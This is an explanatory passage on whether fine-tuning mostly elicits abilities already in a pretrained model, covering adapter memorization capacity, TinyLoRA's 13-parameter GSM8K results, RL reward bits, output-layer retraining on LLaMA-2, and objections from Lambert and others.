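An adapter can run out of capacity sooner than a whole model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that LoRA adapters on a very small model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight. At that rate, 9 to 15 million adapter weights could hold all of the compressed MetaMathQA. Storing 20 billion tokens of raw text, at half a bit per token, would take billions of adapter weights if the model had to absorb all of it. This is consistent with Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA came close to full fine-tuning on math questions but fell well behind on raw text.

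### Why a little information can change a score a lot

The limit applies to new information, not to test scores. A model that already has several ways of responding may need only a few bits to pick the right one. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable replies. Choosing among 1,024 equally likely interpretations takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, which a single well-chosen example can supply.

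Experiments on real models also show that elicitation can take very little information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. *Bits That Count*, which measures excess description length across several model families, found that reaching a given score takes orders of magnitude less information when the model already has the ability than when training has to teach it. In many cases, a few bits from one example produced a large part of the gain.

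Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this furthest for GSM8K. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds a correction to each weight matrix W from pieces that stay fixed:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W, and the P matrices are random, so training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many matrices can share. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K with 13 such numbers (26 bytes), and to 95% with 120. SFT on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

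The team thinks SFT needs more room because nothing in a worked solution marks which parts matter, so the model has to store both the wording and the method. RL supplies far less information. The model writes the attempts itself, so the only outside information besides the problems is the reward, which is at most 1 bit per attempt if it only marks the attempt right or wrong. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, the rewards for about 1.1 million attempts could therefore have supplied at most about 1.1 million bits, or 140 kilobytes. Yet the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 13.0% to 55.7%.

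The 13-number result may overstate how much the model learned about arithmetic. In another of the team's tables, which takes its starting scores from a different group, the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers adds less than 4 points. But on MATH500, training 13 numbers raises the score from 64.6% to 74.6%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raises it only to 78.2%. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers than Llama models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems.

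A small number of bits does not always mean that fine-tuning only elicited an existing ability, either. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, but a program that starts with only those rules can become a very strong player by playing against itself. By the count above, its final weights contain no more information than the rules and the training code, although it has clearly acquired an ability. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) traces such puzzles to the standard theories of information, which assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out everything that follows from the rules. A real model has to spend computation to do so, and that computation can turn information it already has into a form it can use. RL on math problems might create new skills in this way while adding almost no outside information. The program lengths also leave out this computation,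 since they do not include the search that found the 13 numbers or the worked examples.

The limit on how much information fine-tuning can add does not limit how much it can erase. A one-line program, for example, can erase everything a model knows by setting every weight to zero. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can likewise erase much of what a model knew, even though it can add only a little information.

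These measurements also leave open whether math training transfers to code. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested math, translation and instruction following, but not programming, and each task has its own complexity. In their terms, math training would transfer to programming if it shortened the program needed for a good HumanEval score. Training that makes GSM8K easier does not necessarily do this.

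### Three objections and the replies to them

Raghavendra and colleagues object that scores on math and programming keep rising with the number of examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition includes the target score, and a higher target can require more information. Olmo3-32B gets most of its gain from a few hundred bytes, and the rest may take far more data than they tried. This reply reconciles the measurements but drops part of the original claim in *LIMA*, which predicted that a small set of examples would be enough. Under the new version, a dataset of any size can count as small if pretraining was large enough, and without a threshold it is hard to say what result would refute the claim.

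*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) offered a stricter test of what is superficial. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and its output layer converts that list into a score for each possible next token. The researchers retrained only the output layer of LLaMA-2 base models to imitate the probabilities of Meta's chat versions. They counted whatever the base model could learn this way as superficial, because the earlier layers still processed the text exactly as before.

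| Model | GSM8K, base (%) | Output layer retrained (%) | Chat version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |

Retraining the output layer produced 53% of the chat version's gain in the smaller model and 62% in the larger one. In one problem, a customer buys donuts for $204, cupcakes for $160 and cheesecakes for $330. The base model added up the prices per dozen. With its output layer retrained, it calculated all three costs correctly but gave their sum as $894. The chat version gave the right total, $694. Chen, Perin and colleagues conclude that the retrained layer supplied the step-by-step style, while correct calculation depends on deeper changes.

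Even the 53% may mostly reflect format, because Biderman and colleagues measured the same 7-billion-weight base model at 14.5% on GSM8K, slightly above its score here with a retrained output layer. If so, hardly any of the improvement in arithmetic was superficial in this sense, which strengthens the objection.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that there is no reason to restrict "superficial" to the last layer. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than others they had found. The output layer of LLaMA-2 7B alone has about 131 million weights, while TinyLoRA's 13 numbers affect matrices throughout a network. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how many bits it takes to describe a change, whereas the other team measures where in the network the change has to happen. A change can require altering layers before the last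 one and still take few bits to describe, and better arithmetic in a fine-tuned model may often be a change of this kind.

The third objection concerns the scale of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accepts that the base model determines most of a final model's potential. Changing only the post-training can still improve a model, and the Allen Institute for AI raised OLMoE's average score from 35 to 48 this way. Lambert rejects the word "superficial" because, although a few thousand examples can improve chat ratings a lot without improving harder skills, RL on math problems can teach a base model to write full chains of thought and raise its scores on a range of reasoning tests.

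Interconnects' blog post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* makes much the same argument and treats RL's efficiency as the best evidence for elicitation. One supervised project used up to 14.3 million examples to improve a model's math, and RL on a few thousand problems could do much better. The post adds that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and often safer to assume that the model was exposed to it in pretraining.

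In a 2026 addition to the book, Lambert narrowed the claim, predicting that the elicitation view will hold only for lighter post-training. RL accounted for only about 5% of the computing that went into DeepSeek-R1, but developers have been using more computing for RL. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Lambert, as they do to Raghavendra and colleagues, that high scores may simply need more information. That reply does not address the growth in computing, because a short program can run for months. Lambert and the hypothesis's defenders largely agree about fine-tuning on a modest dataset, which is light by any of these standards.
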